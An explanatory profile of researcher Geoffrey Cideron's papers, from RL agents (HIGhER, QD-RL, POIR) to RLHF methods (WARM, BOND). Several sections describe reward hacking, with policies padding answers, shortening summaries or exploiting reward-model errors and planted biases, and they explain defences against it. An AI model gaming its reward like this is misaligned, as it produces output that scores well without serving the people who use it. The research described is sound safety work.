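# Geoffrey Cideron: from reinforcement learning research to alignment work at Google DeepMind

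## Who is Geoffrey Cideron, and what is documented about the career?

Geoffrey Cideron is a machine-learning researcher. The earliest papers under that name, from 2019, are about agents that learn to follow written instructions. By 2024, the papers are about language models and music generators that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, trained on human preferences. Most of the papers use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The later ones belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

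Nearly everything public about the career comes from the title pages of Cideron's papers. In September 2025, the *Geoffrey Cideron* page on dblp, a free computer science bibliography, listed about a dozen separate works. Cideron is first author of six, a position that by custom in machine learning goes to whoever did most of the work. All the papers have co-authors, so their arguments are joint and not necessarily Cideron's own views.

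### From Lille to Google DeepMind

The earliest of these papers is *HIGhER*, first released in October 2019 under a different title. It describes a method that lets an agent learn from its failed attempts at an instruction. The retitled version lists Cideron's affiliations as the University of Lille, its computer science laboratory CRIStAL, and the French public research bodies CNRS and Inria. A footnote credits Cideron and Mathieu Seurin equally. The other two authors, Florian Strub and Olivier Pietquin, already worked in Paris for DeepMind and Google's Brain team respectively, which later merged to form Cideron's employer, Google DeepMind.

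By June 2020 Cideron had an e-mail address at InstaDeep, an AI company, and was first author of a paper with Pierrot, InstaDeep's chief executive Karim Beguir, and others. The paper, *QD-RL* (2020), describes a method for training a population of agents to be both successful and different from one another. It is unclear how long the connection with InstaDeep lasted. A 2022 InstaDeep article lists a "Geoffroy Cideron" among its authors, and an evolutionary computation conference published another joint paper that year, but papers often appear long after an author has moved on, so neither is evidence that Cideron worked at InstaDeep in 2022. By September 2022 Cideron was first author of a paper with Google co-authors on turning numerical codes back into sentences.

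Cideron had a Google affiliation in print by May 2023, on *Get Back Here* (2023), a paper with Tabanpour and colleagues about robots that imitate human demonstrations. The paper lists the affiliation as "Google Research, Brain Team", which was already out of date. In April 2023 Google had merged Brain, including its Paris group, with DeepMind, a London company it had owned since 2014, to form Google DeepMind. The "Google DeepMind" affiliation on Cideron's papers from January 2024 reflects this merger and gives no reason to suppose a change of employer.

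The papers don't show which degrees Cideron holds, whether they include a doctorate, whether the posts at Lille and InstaDeep were internships or regular jobs, or exactly when Cideron joined Google.

### Collaborators

Pietquin links Cideron's Lille and Google periods, having written five papers with Cideron from 2019 to 2024. Matthieu Geist co-wrote three papers with Cideron in 2023 and 2024, and was among the first members of Google Brain in France, according to the Earth Species Project's *Matthieu Geist* page. Pietquin and Geist had both left for Cohere, which builds language models, by the time *MusicRL*, a music paper by Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, came out in February 2024.

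Cideron's later papers come from a stable group of collaborators. Léonard Hussenot and Olivier Bachem are each on nine of the ten papers that Cideron wrote with Google researchers from 2022 on. Johan Ferret joined in June 2023, on a paper about keeping summaries factually consistent with their source texts. Alexandre Ramé joined in January 2024 as first author of WARM, a method for merging several models that score output quality into one. Cideron is fifth of seven authors on that paper, and tenth of twenty on BOND, a July 2024 method that trains a model to match the best of several of its own attempts. Cideron's clearest lead role in the group is on music, as first author of MusicRL and of a paper on keeping generated music varied, on which Ramé is last author.

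### The latest evidence of Cideron's role

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) describes a family of language models that anyone may download. Cideron is its twelfth named author, well ahead of a long alphabetical list of contributors. The newest paper with Cideron's name is the *MedGemma Technical Report* (July 2025), about a medical version of the same models. It lists Cideron under "Contributors", in a run of sixteen names that matches the first sixteen in the Gemma 3 list, in the same order, so the credit is probably for the underlying model and not for medical research.

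The last firm evidence of Cideron's role at Google DeepMind is from July 2025. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, published in July 2026, does not include Cideron in either of its two lists of contributors. Fourteen of the same sixteen people are core contributors to Gemma 4, including Ferret and Ramé, and the exceptions are Cideron and Thomas Mesnard. Bachem and Hussenot are core contributors too. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, published in August 2026, does not list Cideron as a contributor either. These absences would be equally consistent with leaving Google DeepMind or moving to another of its projects.

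No interview, talk or post by Cideron on AI risk or governance has come to light.

### Policies, rewards and human feedback

In RL, the policy is the rule for choosing the next action. In Cideron's papers, it is a neural network. The reward is a number that measures how well the system is doing, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. In the HIGhER experiments, for example, an agent in a ten-by-ten grid receives an instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". It can go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up an object, and it earns a reward only if it picks up one that fits the description. If it picks up the wrong object or uses up 40 steps, the attempt ends without a reward. The agent isn't told which actions helped, so it has to learn over many attempts which ones tend to come before a reward.

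A language model fits the same scheme. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the model is the policy. A music model like the one in MusicRL works the same way, except that its tokens represent short stretches of sound.

Such a model first learns to predict the next token in existing text or recordings. Cideron and colleagues point out in the MusicRL paper that this task contains no information about what listeners find appealing. A score for the finished piece would supply that information. But the model picks each token by random draw, and the usual way of training a network fails at that step because it has to follow the slope of the score back through the whole calculation.

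RL works around this by sampling. In the version the MusicRL team used, the model generates a piece and receives a score, while a second network predicts the model's average score. If the prediction is 0.5 and the piece scores 0.8, training makes the tokens in that piece somewhat more likely, in proportion to the 0.3 difference. A score of 0.2 would make them less likely.

Cideron and colleagues note in their robotics paper that a reward can be hard to specify, and music is one example. Earlier researchers wrote rules for it by hand, such as staying in key, repeating motifs, and not repeating a note too often. Such rules can be incomplete or contradict each other, and a piece that follows them all can still be dull.

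Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the rules with a reward learned from people's judgments. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text or audio, and so belongs to what researchers call post-training. There are three steps:

1. People compare outputs. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this many thousands of times.
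2. The developers train a reward model on these choices. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would be likelier to choose.
3. RL trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the method to Atari games in 2017. Others applied it to text, and by 2023 it was a standard part of building chatbots such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

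The second step needs a way to get from choices to numbers, since nobody in the first step gave a score. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Where a person chose A, it raises $r_A$ relative to $r_B$, with the strongest adjustment where the network had given that choice a low probability. A single score, such as 3, has meaning only in comparison with another.

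The formula also puts all answers on a single scale for all listeners. If half of them prefer a techno track to a guitar solo and the other half prefer the solo, the two pieces get the same score, just as they would if every listener were indifferent. The choice of raters also matters, because paid raters may differ from the people who will use the system. Cideron and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting preferences from users of their music model.

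### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly. If people in the first step tended to choose longer answers because these often contained more, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. RL will then train the policy to pad its answers. This is reward hacking, also known as over-optimisation, in which the policy gets a high score from the reward model without doing what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including overrated answers. The problem tends to get worse as training goes on, since the policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

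The standard defence is to keep the policy close to the model from which it started. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible outputs $a$. Take a choice between two tokens. If the starting model gave the first a 50% chance and training raises this to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the starting model gave it only 1%, going to 90% costs about 3.8, ten times as much. Large departures from the original habits are expensive, above all towards things the original model hardly ever did.

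RLHF subtracts a KL divergence penalty from the reward, so the policy maximises the average of $r$ minus $\beta D_{KL}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. MusicRL makes the same trade-off but weights the reward by $1-\alpha$ and the penalty by $\alpha$.

The policy that strikes the best possible balance multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose people like two answers equally and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but the reward model wrongly scores one of them a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the overrated answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often, so a small error in the reward model determines nearly all of the policy's behaviour.

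A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it holds back departures that people would welcome as well as those that exploit an error. If $\beta$ is large enough, the model barely changes and the human feedback is wasted. Researchers therefore also try to make the reward model itself harder to exploit, which was the purpose of WARM.

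## What did Cideron study before working on language models?

Cideron's earlier papers are about agents that act in simulated worlds, and each addresses a problem with the reward. HIGhER (2019) deals with an agent that rarely gets a reward. In QD-RL (2020), the agent gets a reward at every step, but following it leads to a dead end. The robots in *Get Back Here* (2023), which introduced a method named POIR, have no reward for the task, only recordings of a person doing it. This robotics paper came out some months after Cideron's first paper on generating sentences, so not all of these papers came before the language work.

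### Learning from failed instructions

The agent in HIGhER has to fetch an object that matches a written description. At first it can neither interpret the words nor navigate the grid, so nearly all its attempts fail, and it learns little from attempts that earn no reward. Cideron and colleagues tried deep Q-learning, a standard RL method that trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. After five million steps, the agent still succeeded only about 10% of the time.

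HIGhER builds on hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to one spot on a table but pushes it to another. The attempt fails, but the same movements would have been right if the second spot had been the goal. The method therefore stores the episode twice in the agent's memory, once as it happened, without a reward, and once with a reward and the goal changed to the spot the puck reached. The network takes the goal as one of its inputs, so what it learns about reaching one spot helps it reach others.

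The substitute goal for the puck is just its final position, but when the goal is a sentence, something has to turn the final scene into words. Earlier work left this to an expert or a hand-written program. HIGhER trains a second network, the instruction generator, on the agent's own successes. Whenever the agent earns a reward, the instruction must have correctly described what it picked up, so the final scene and the instruction form a reliable training pair that nobody has to label.

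Suppose an agent is told to fetch a blue ball but picks up a red key, and the episode ends without a reward. The generator receives the final scene and outputs "fetch a red key". HIGhER keeps the failed episode and adds a copy with this new instruction and a reward at the last step. From the copy, the agent can learn something about walking up to objects and about the words "red" and "key", even if it has never fetched a red key on request.

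In the experiments, each room held ten objects. Objects varied in type, colour, shade and size, which gave 300 possible combinations. The team used 240 for training and kept the other 60 for testing. The test instructions combined words from the training data in new ways. For example, the training data included "large", "dark", "blue" and "key", but never all four together. The generator could describe some of these new combinations correctly even with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

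The team switched on the relabelling after 1,000 successes. The generator got only about 18% of instructions right at that point, but the agent's success rate still began to climb. More successes gave the generator more training pairs, and its accuracy rose to 78% after five million steps. Over the course of training, the share of steps in the agent's memory that came from relabelled episodes fell from about 40% to 15%, while the share from real successes rose from about 10% to 60%, leaving aside attempts that ran out of time.

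HIGhER performed nearly as well as an agent that used a program to relabel its failures perfectly, which is the upper limit for the method. Another approach, which gave the agent a quarter of a point for each matching attribute, also worked well. But its designer must know in advance which attributes matter, and partial credit can change which behaviour is best.

A generator with 78% accuracy did almost as well as a perfect one. Cideron and colleagues had separately tested the effect of errors by corrupting the perfect labels. When each attribute had a 50% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, only about one instruction in 16 was entirely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with clean labels. Relabelling helped even at 80% corruption. The environment may explain some of this tolerance. On average, 1.7 attributes were enough to single out the right object, so a description with two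 errors could still be useful.

The generator can't learn until the agent has succeeded a few times by chance. This isn't much of a problem in a small room with ten objects, but in a large building an untrained agent might never fetch the right one. In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) call the assumption that these early successes will occur "prohibitive". They also point out that HIGhER still needs someone to supply a test of whether a scene satisfies an instruction, which is easy in a simulator but often hard elsewhere. And because the generator is trained only on the last moments of episodes, it can't reliably describe earlier ones, whereas the original method can learn from several points in a single failure. When Denamganaï and colleagues ran an extended version of HIGhER on a similar task, it succeeded 16% of the time after 200,000 steps, against 13% without relabelling.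 The test was small and the training run short, but the result suggests that the early gains can be modest.

HIGhER describes one final scene at a time, so it can't produce an instruction to avoid something, such as a red ball, or one that either of two objects would satisfy. Cideron and colleagues suggest showing the generator several episodes that share an instruction, but they didn't try it.

### Rewards that lead to a dead end

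QD-RL addresses deceptive rewards, which point the agent in the wrong direction. In the Ant-Maze task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Its reward at each step is higher the closer it is to the goal in a straight line. But a wall blocks the direct path, so the robot must first walk away from the goal, which lowers its reward. An RL agent that has learned to increase its reward walks up to the wall and stays there.

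Quality-diversity methods deal with this by looking for many different solutions that all perform well. Some agents go to parts of the maze only because no agent has been there, and one of those parts may be on the way to the goal. Earlier methods mostly relied on evolution, which makes random changes to the agents' networks, runs the agents, and keeps the good or unusual ones. This takes an enormous amount of experience, because a whole episode of thousands of steps is used only to evaluate one random change. Cideron and colleagues replaced the random changes with RL.

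To do that they needed novelty in the form of a reward. If $o$ is the ant's position, and $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are the $k$ nearest positions at which earlier agents finished, then the novelty of $o$ is the average squared distance to them:

$$N(o) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \| o - o_j \|^2$$

An agent can collect $N$ at each step like an ordinary reward, so the usual RL methods can increase it. But a place stops being novel once agents have been there, so QD-RL has to keep recalculating the scores.

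QD-RL trains half of the agents to increase their return, meaning the total ordinary reward, and half to increase novelty. It then runs them all and adds them to an archive of every agent so far. The next generation comes from the archive's Pareto front, which consists of the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose four agents have these scores:

| Agent | Return | Novelty |
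|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 9 |

B is better than C in both respects, so C is excluded. A, B and D form the front, even though D gets almost no reward. If the next generation needs more than three agents, QD-RL keeps these three and finds the front of the remaining agents.

The team tested the method's parts separately on a simpler task, moving a point through a maze, and found that most of the benefit came from training for novelty and selecting agents well. Four agents trained only for return got stuck at a wall, while four trained only for novelty sometimes got past it. Selecting the novelty-trained agents from the Pareto front made their results much better and more consistent. Training half of the agents for return, as in the full method, improved results slightly more.

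Cideron and colleagues report that on Ant-Maze, QD-RL needed less than a fifteenth as much simulator experience as its evolutionary counterparts. Those methods also seek diversity, so QD-RL wasn't only being compared with algorithms that were bound to get stuck.

The method had changed a good deal by 2022, when it became *Diversity Policy Gradient*. InstaDeep credits that paper to Thomas Pierrot and Valentin Macé, along with Cideron and others. The new version replaces the Pareto front with a MAP-Elites grid. Each cell represents a small region and holds the best agent that has finished there. A new agent enters the grid if it reaches an empty cell or outperforms the agent already in the cell. The new version also compares the ant's position at each step with places that earlier agents passed through, as well as places where they stopped. Olivier Sigaud, a co-author of both versions, treats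 them as two implementations of one approach in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022).

The revised method solved Ant-Maze in about 84 million steps, while the two evolutionary methods that also solved it took more than 20 billion, a ratio of about 250. It is unclear how much of the ratio's increase from 15 is due to the grid. The revised method also ran on 10 processor cores for two days, while its competitors used 1,000 cores. After training, the grid holds a collection of agents. When the team moved the goal to a random place, trying 20 of these agents was usually enough to find one that did well without further training.

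Pierrot, Cideron and their co-authors also tried a simpler method, training every agent on the sum of the two rewards. In a task where the ant starts in front of a three-sided trap and earns reward for running forwards, this method scored 1,013, compared with 1,540 for agents that trained on one reward at a time. This is probably because return and novelty often conflict, so the two signals cancel out when combined.

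All this depends on a person deciding what counts as different. In a maze, position is a natural choice. For ordinary walking tasks, where gait is what matters, the team found it hard to define a step-by-step measure of novelty that matched the variety they wanted, and they suggested bringing back some random mutation. Researchers have since applied the general idea to language models, whose answers tend to become less varied during RL. *EliteReplay* (2026) describes a method that collects distinct correct solutions from the original model and replays them during post-training. Cideron's own later work addressed the same problem in music generation with a reward for diversity.

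### Imitating a person without a reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the action a person took in each recorded situation. It works well as long as a robot stays in situations like those in the recordings. But if a robot arm starts too far left, or drifts there through a small error, the network has no relevant examples and its next action may take the arm further off course. POIR (Planning from Offline Imitation Rewards) adds a planner that steers the robot back to familiar states.

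Before each movement, the planner generates 4,000 possible sequences of five actions. To build a sequence, it takes the action that behaviour cloning recommends, adds random noise, uses a learned world model to predict the resulting state, and repeats the process from there. It then scores each sequence with an imitation reward, which is high in states like those the person visited. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Nothing in this procedure refers to the task itself. The planner only steers the robot back towards states where behaviour cloning is reliable, so that behaviour cloning can carry out the task.

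Cideron and colleagues tried several imitation rewards. The most direct is minus the distance from the robot's state to the nearest state in the demonstrations. This means searching all the recorded states for each prediction, which gets slow with a large dataset. The alternative is ensemble disagreement. The team trained 27 behaviour-cloning networks on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting values. In states like the recorded ones, the networks have all learned to give much the same answer. Elsewhere nothing has made them agree, so their answers tend to spread out. If $\pi_i(s)$ is the action that network $i$ recommends in state $s$, the reward is

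$$r(s) = -\max_{i,j} \| \pi_i(s) - \pi_j(s) \|$$

or minus the largest gap between any two recommendations. Another version uses the disagreement between 27 world models about what will happen next. Either way the signal is indirect, because networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Ensembles come up again in Cideron's work on reward models.

The tests used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: lifting a cube, placing a can in a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. Each task had 200 demonstrations by a single skilled operator. The arm started each demonstration near the same position, with random variation of size 0.02. The team then increased the variation to as much as 0.4, enough for the arm to start at either side of the table.

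For placing the can, these are the success rates of behaviour cloning (averaged over the ensemble) and of POIR with the reward based on disagreement between cloned policies:

| Variation in starting position | Behaviour cloning | POIR, demonstrations only | POIR after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (as demonstrated) | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 33% | 50% |
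| 0.4 | 5% | 25% | 40% |

Cideron and colleagues reported a gain from planning of 20 to 30% for a moderate shift of 0.1, before any practice. The figures in the table come from an appendix to the same paper and show a larger gain of 37 percentage points for this version. The last column is for robots that had spent 500,000 more steps in the altered conditions. They still received no reward for the task, but the experience improved the world model, which improved the planner's predictions.

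The results on the other tasks were less impressive. With demonstrations alone, this version of POIR was slightly worse than behaviour cloning at lifting the cube from some starting positions (77% against 85% at a shift of 0.1), although practice made it the better of the two. At the largest shift, neither method succeeded at the nut task more than 3% of the time, and practice raised POIR's success rate only to 8%.

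POIR also handled missed grasps better. The behaviour-cloning robot carried on as if it were holding the object, while the POIR robot often went back and tried again, although nobody had programmed it to do so. This may be because an arm moving away with an empty gripper is in a state that never occurs in successful demonstrations, and the nearest familiar state is the one before the grasp.

The method needs all its parts. The planner never succeeded at any task when it started from random actions instead of behaviour cloning. A standard RL algorithm trained on the disagreement reward alone also failed at every task, which suggests that staying in familiar situations is too weak a goal to teach a task from scratch.

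Cideron and colleagues didn't test POIR on a physical robot, though earlier research had found that results in this simulator are a good guide to results on real robots. The robot's state was a list of 10 to 14 numbers, and distances between camera images would be much harder to use than distances between these lists.

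## What did Cideron's team do to make language-model training follow human preferences?

Cideron's first language paper, *vec2text with Round-Trip Translations* (September 2022), was partly about making RL easier. A language model builds a sentence from many small choices, one per token. Cideron and colleagues worked on a way to replace these with one choice. An RL system would pick a point in a space of numerical codes, and a separate model would turn the point into a sentence. For this to work, every possible sentence must have a code, neighbouring codes must have similar meanings, and the output must be fluent and varied.

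The team trained a network with 250 million parameters to compress each of 400 million web sentences into a code and then reconstruct the sentence from that code. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which tends to produce paraphrases, and used the results as extra training data. The resulting model did much better than networks trained only to copy sentences or to repair damaged ones. Cideron's later language papers apply reinforcement learning to ordinary models that generate text one token at a time.

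### Rewarding summaries that the source supports

When language models summarize an article, they often add plausible details that are not in the original. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to discourage this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Cideron is fifth of the 19 authors, but that part of the list is alphabetical, so the position doesn't indicate how much Cideron contributed.

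The reward comes from an entailment model, a network trained to predict whether one text supports another. The model estimates the probability that the article supports the summary, and the reward is the logarithm of this probability. A summary rated 90% likely to be supported gets about −0.1, and one rated 10% likely gets about −2.3. Nobody has to compare summaries or write a reference summary. But a very short or vague summary could also score well, so the team added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a model that already wrote good summaries.

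They trained on BBC news articles, with the opening sentence of each serving as its summary. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary:

| Source of the summary | Supported by the article | Covers the important points | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before RL | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Model after RL | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| BBC's opening sentence | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

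The BBC sentences did badly because they often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported facts.

About 95% of the summaries from the model after RL passed the entailment model's check, a much higher share than the raters accepted. Raters had instructions to reject a summary for any slight deviation, which explains some of the gap. But most of the errors they found were small additions, such as a name or a job title. The entailment model, which provided the reward, didn't detect most of these, so RL couldn't train them away.

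Training also led to some reward hacking. The smallest of three models, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the BBC's, because shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. The two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length under the same settings.

### Why reward models fail

An entailment model checks one quality. For overall quality, developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences, but the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, including Cideron, tried to reduce those errors by averaging several reward models. They present this as safety research and warn that reward hacking can produce flattery, amplify social biases and become dangerous as people rely on language models for important decisions.

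They name two causes. The first is distribution shift, in which the policy drifts during RL towards answers unlike those in the comparisons. The reward model can give these answers extreme scores, and an undeserved high score pushes the policy still further from the comparisons.

The second cause is inconsistent labels. People who compare answers get tired, misunderstand the task, or judge by simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points and politeness. They also have different values. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A large network can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, and then give bad scores to similar answers.

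### How WARM works

WARM stands for "weight averaged reward models". The weights are a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take one pre-trained language model, already fine-tuned for the task, as the common starting point.
2. Train $M$ reward models from it on the same comparisons, but show them the data in different orders and vary settings such as the learning rate.
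3. Average each parameter across the $M$ networks. If $\phi_i$ is the full list of parameters of network $i$, the final reward model has parameters

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

It isn't obvious that the third step should work. Two networks trained from scratch can store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging them then usually gives a useless network. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to stay close enough to avoid this. Researchers call the property linear mode connectivity. If $\text{Acc}(\phi)$ is the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, then for any mix $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

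$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\geq\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

If two reward models are each right 76% of the time, a network that averages their weights should be right at least that often. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models by testing them on summaries from language models that had not supplied the training data. The averaged networks were more accurate than the individual ones, but by less than one percentage point.

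Averaging the networks helps only if they also differ from one another, so the team tried starting the reward models from different points along a single fine-tuning run. They named this variation Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry. Averaging several snapshots from the training of one reward model took less computation but worked less well, probably because the snapshots were too similar.

The usual alternative is an ensemble, which keeps all the reward models and averages their scores. An ensemble of six needs six times the memory and computation of a single model to score each answer, and RL requires many scores. WARM also trains six networks, but afterwards it runs only one.

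### Why averaging weights can suppress memorised errors

A very small network can illustrate another possible advantage of averaging weights. Suppose the first layer detects features of an answer and the second sets how much each feature counts towards the score. A feature's effect is its weight in the first layer times its weight in the second.

One run might learn a spurious feature, such as an odd phrase that appeared in a few wrongly labelled examples. The feature has one weight in each of two layers, and both weights are 1 in that run and 0 in another. Its effect is the product of the two weights, so it is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. An ensemble averages the two effects to get 0.5. WARM averages the weights in each layer, so both become 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A useful feature that both runs learned keeps its full effect of 1 under either method.

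If a proportion $p$ of runs learn a feature, an ensemble keeps a fraction $p$ of its effect, while weight averaging keeps $p^2$ with two layers and $p^L$ with $L$ layers. For a quirk that one run in ten learns, an ensemble keeps 10% of the effect and weight averaging over two layers keeps 1%. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that a run learns each one completely or not at all, so it explains a tendency but doesn't predict how a real language model will behave. Under the same formula, weight averaging also weakens useful features that few runs learn.

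To test the idea, the team swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. Averaging weights reproduced fewer of these wrong labels than averaging predictions. Averaging weights also did slightly worse on the correct training labels, as expected from a network that memorises less. It did better on summaries from unfamiliar models, but by no more than about two percentage points.

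### The summarisation results

The main experiments used Reddit posts and pairs of summaries of them. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labeled the better summary in each pair, since human labels would have cost more. The team trained ten small reward models on these labels and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from models not represented in the training data. WARM with $M=6$ averaged the weights of the best six.

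During RL, the team measured quality with a separate, larger reward model. Its scores for the policy rose at first and then collapsed, even though the policy was still training to score well on its own reward model. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse and allowed a weaker KL penalty, so the policy could move further from its starting point before it began reward hacking. Going from six networks to ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the best quality reached, perhaps because the last four networks were less accurate.

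In the best-known result, a policy trained with six averaged reward models had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L, which had also labelled the training data, judged the summaries. This is a reasonable test of reward hacking because the reward models were supposed to learn PaLM-L's preferences, so a policy that had merely exploited their mistakes would lose. But no people compared the summaries, so the result doesn't show how much readers would prefer those from the policy trained with averaged models.

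The evidence that WARM beats an ensemble is weaker. The ensemble had only two networks because a larger one would have required too much computing power. WARM with two networks did better, but the experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would have compared.

### Biases that every reward model shares

If every run learns the same bad habit, then $p = 1$ and averaging removes none of it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that if all the reward models rely mainly on a summary's length, WARM probably will too. They also concede that ensembles have the advantage of being able to combine networks with different designs and pre-training, which may have different biases, and that disagreement among an ensemble's members can signal that an answer is unfamiliar. POIR used this kind of signal from cloned policies to steer a robot, but WARM loses it by merging the networks.

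Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a bias of this kind. They trained a language model to answer requests containing "can you" with either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, the judge, preferred the good answers for their quality, so the preferred answers in the data also tended to contain "AI". With an ordinary reward model, RL raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Neither WARM nor the other existing methods they tried solved the problem without making the answers worse. The experiment suggests that WARM's protection against random labelling errors doesn't extend to a consistent pattern in the data. It doesn't show how common such biases are, because the researchers created the link between quality and the word on purpose.

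Developers can instead target a known bias directly, but this has its own risks. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised long answers during RL. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The study did not test WARM.

Other researchers have compared WARM with their own methods for preventing reward hacking. In an experiment in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), WARM and several kinds of ensemble all produced far fewer hacked answers than a standard reward model, but didn't eliminate them. An automatic detector identified the hacked answers.

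The results in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) are less favourable to WARM. The paper is about InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. Its developers compared it with WARM using four language models and four sets of prompts, and GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's answers better overall in all 16 cases. InfoRM also beat an ordinary ensemble in every case, but by a smaller margin than it beat WARM. With the Mistral-7B language model on prompts about helpfulness, for example, InfoRM won 60% of comparisons with WARM and lost 15%, while it won 40% of comparisons with the ensemble and lost 20%.

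This suggests that the ensemble was better than WARM, the opposite of what Ramé and colleagues found. But the two were not compared directly, and the evidence comes from researchers with a competing method, who may have put less effort into tuning WARM. By the same indirect measure, WARM did better than a standard reward model without a KL penalty in 13 of the 16 cases. So WARM probably helps, but its advantage over an ensemble in quality, as opposed to computation, is in doubt.

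Many papers cite WARM without testing it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as earlier work on reward hacking. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) also cites it, but its main comparisons are with other methods. Its own method handles distribution shift by retraining the reward model during RL, emphasizing the old comparisons most similar to the policy's current answers. On Reddit summaries, this raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model. The method needs no new labels, and developers could in principle combine it with weight averaging.

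### BOND: the best of many answers for the price of one

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to use a reward model without RL. The language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This works well, but each request takes about $N$ times as much computation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce such answers at the first attempt. Cideron co-wrote the paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

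They first worked out how likely best-of-N sampling is to return each answer. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the proportion of its answers that score no higher than $y$. When exact repeats are rare, the probability is approximately

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) \approx \pi_0(y) \times N \times q(y)^{N-1}$$

With $N = 4$, the top answer becomes four times as likely as before. An answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely, and one that beats only a tenth of the others becomes 0.004 times as likely.

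BOND uses only the reward model's ranking of answers. In ordinary RLHF, overrating an answer by ten points does much more damage than overrating it by one, but under BOND the two errors have the same effect if they give the answer the same rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely. BOND still needs a good reward model, because training favors an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

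Training then moves the policy towards this distribution. One way is to imitate the winning answers, which preserves variety but can leave the policy producing too many mediocre ones. Another is to have the policy generate its own answers and reinforce those that rank well, which can narrow its output to a few kinds of answer. BOND combines the two. In tests on news summaries, with an entailment model as the reward, the combination came closer to true best-of-N sampling than either method alone.

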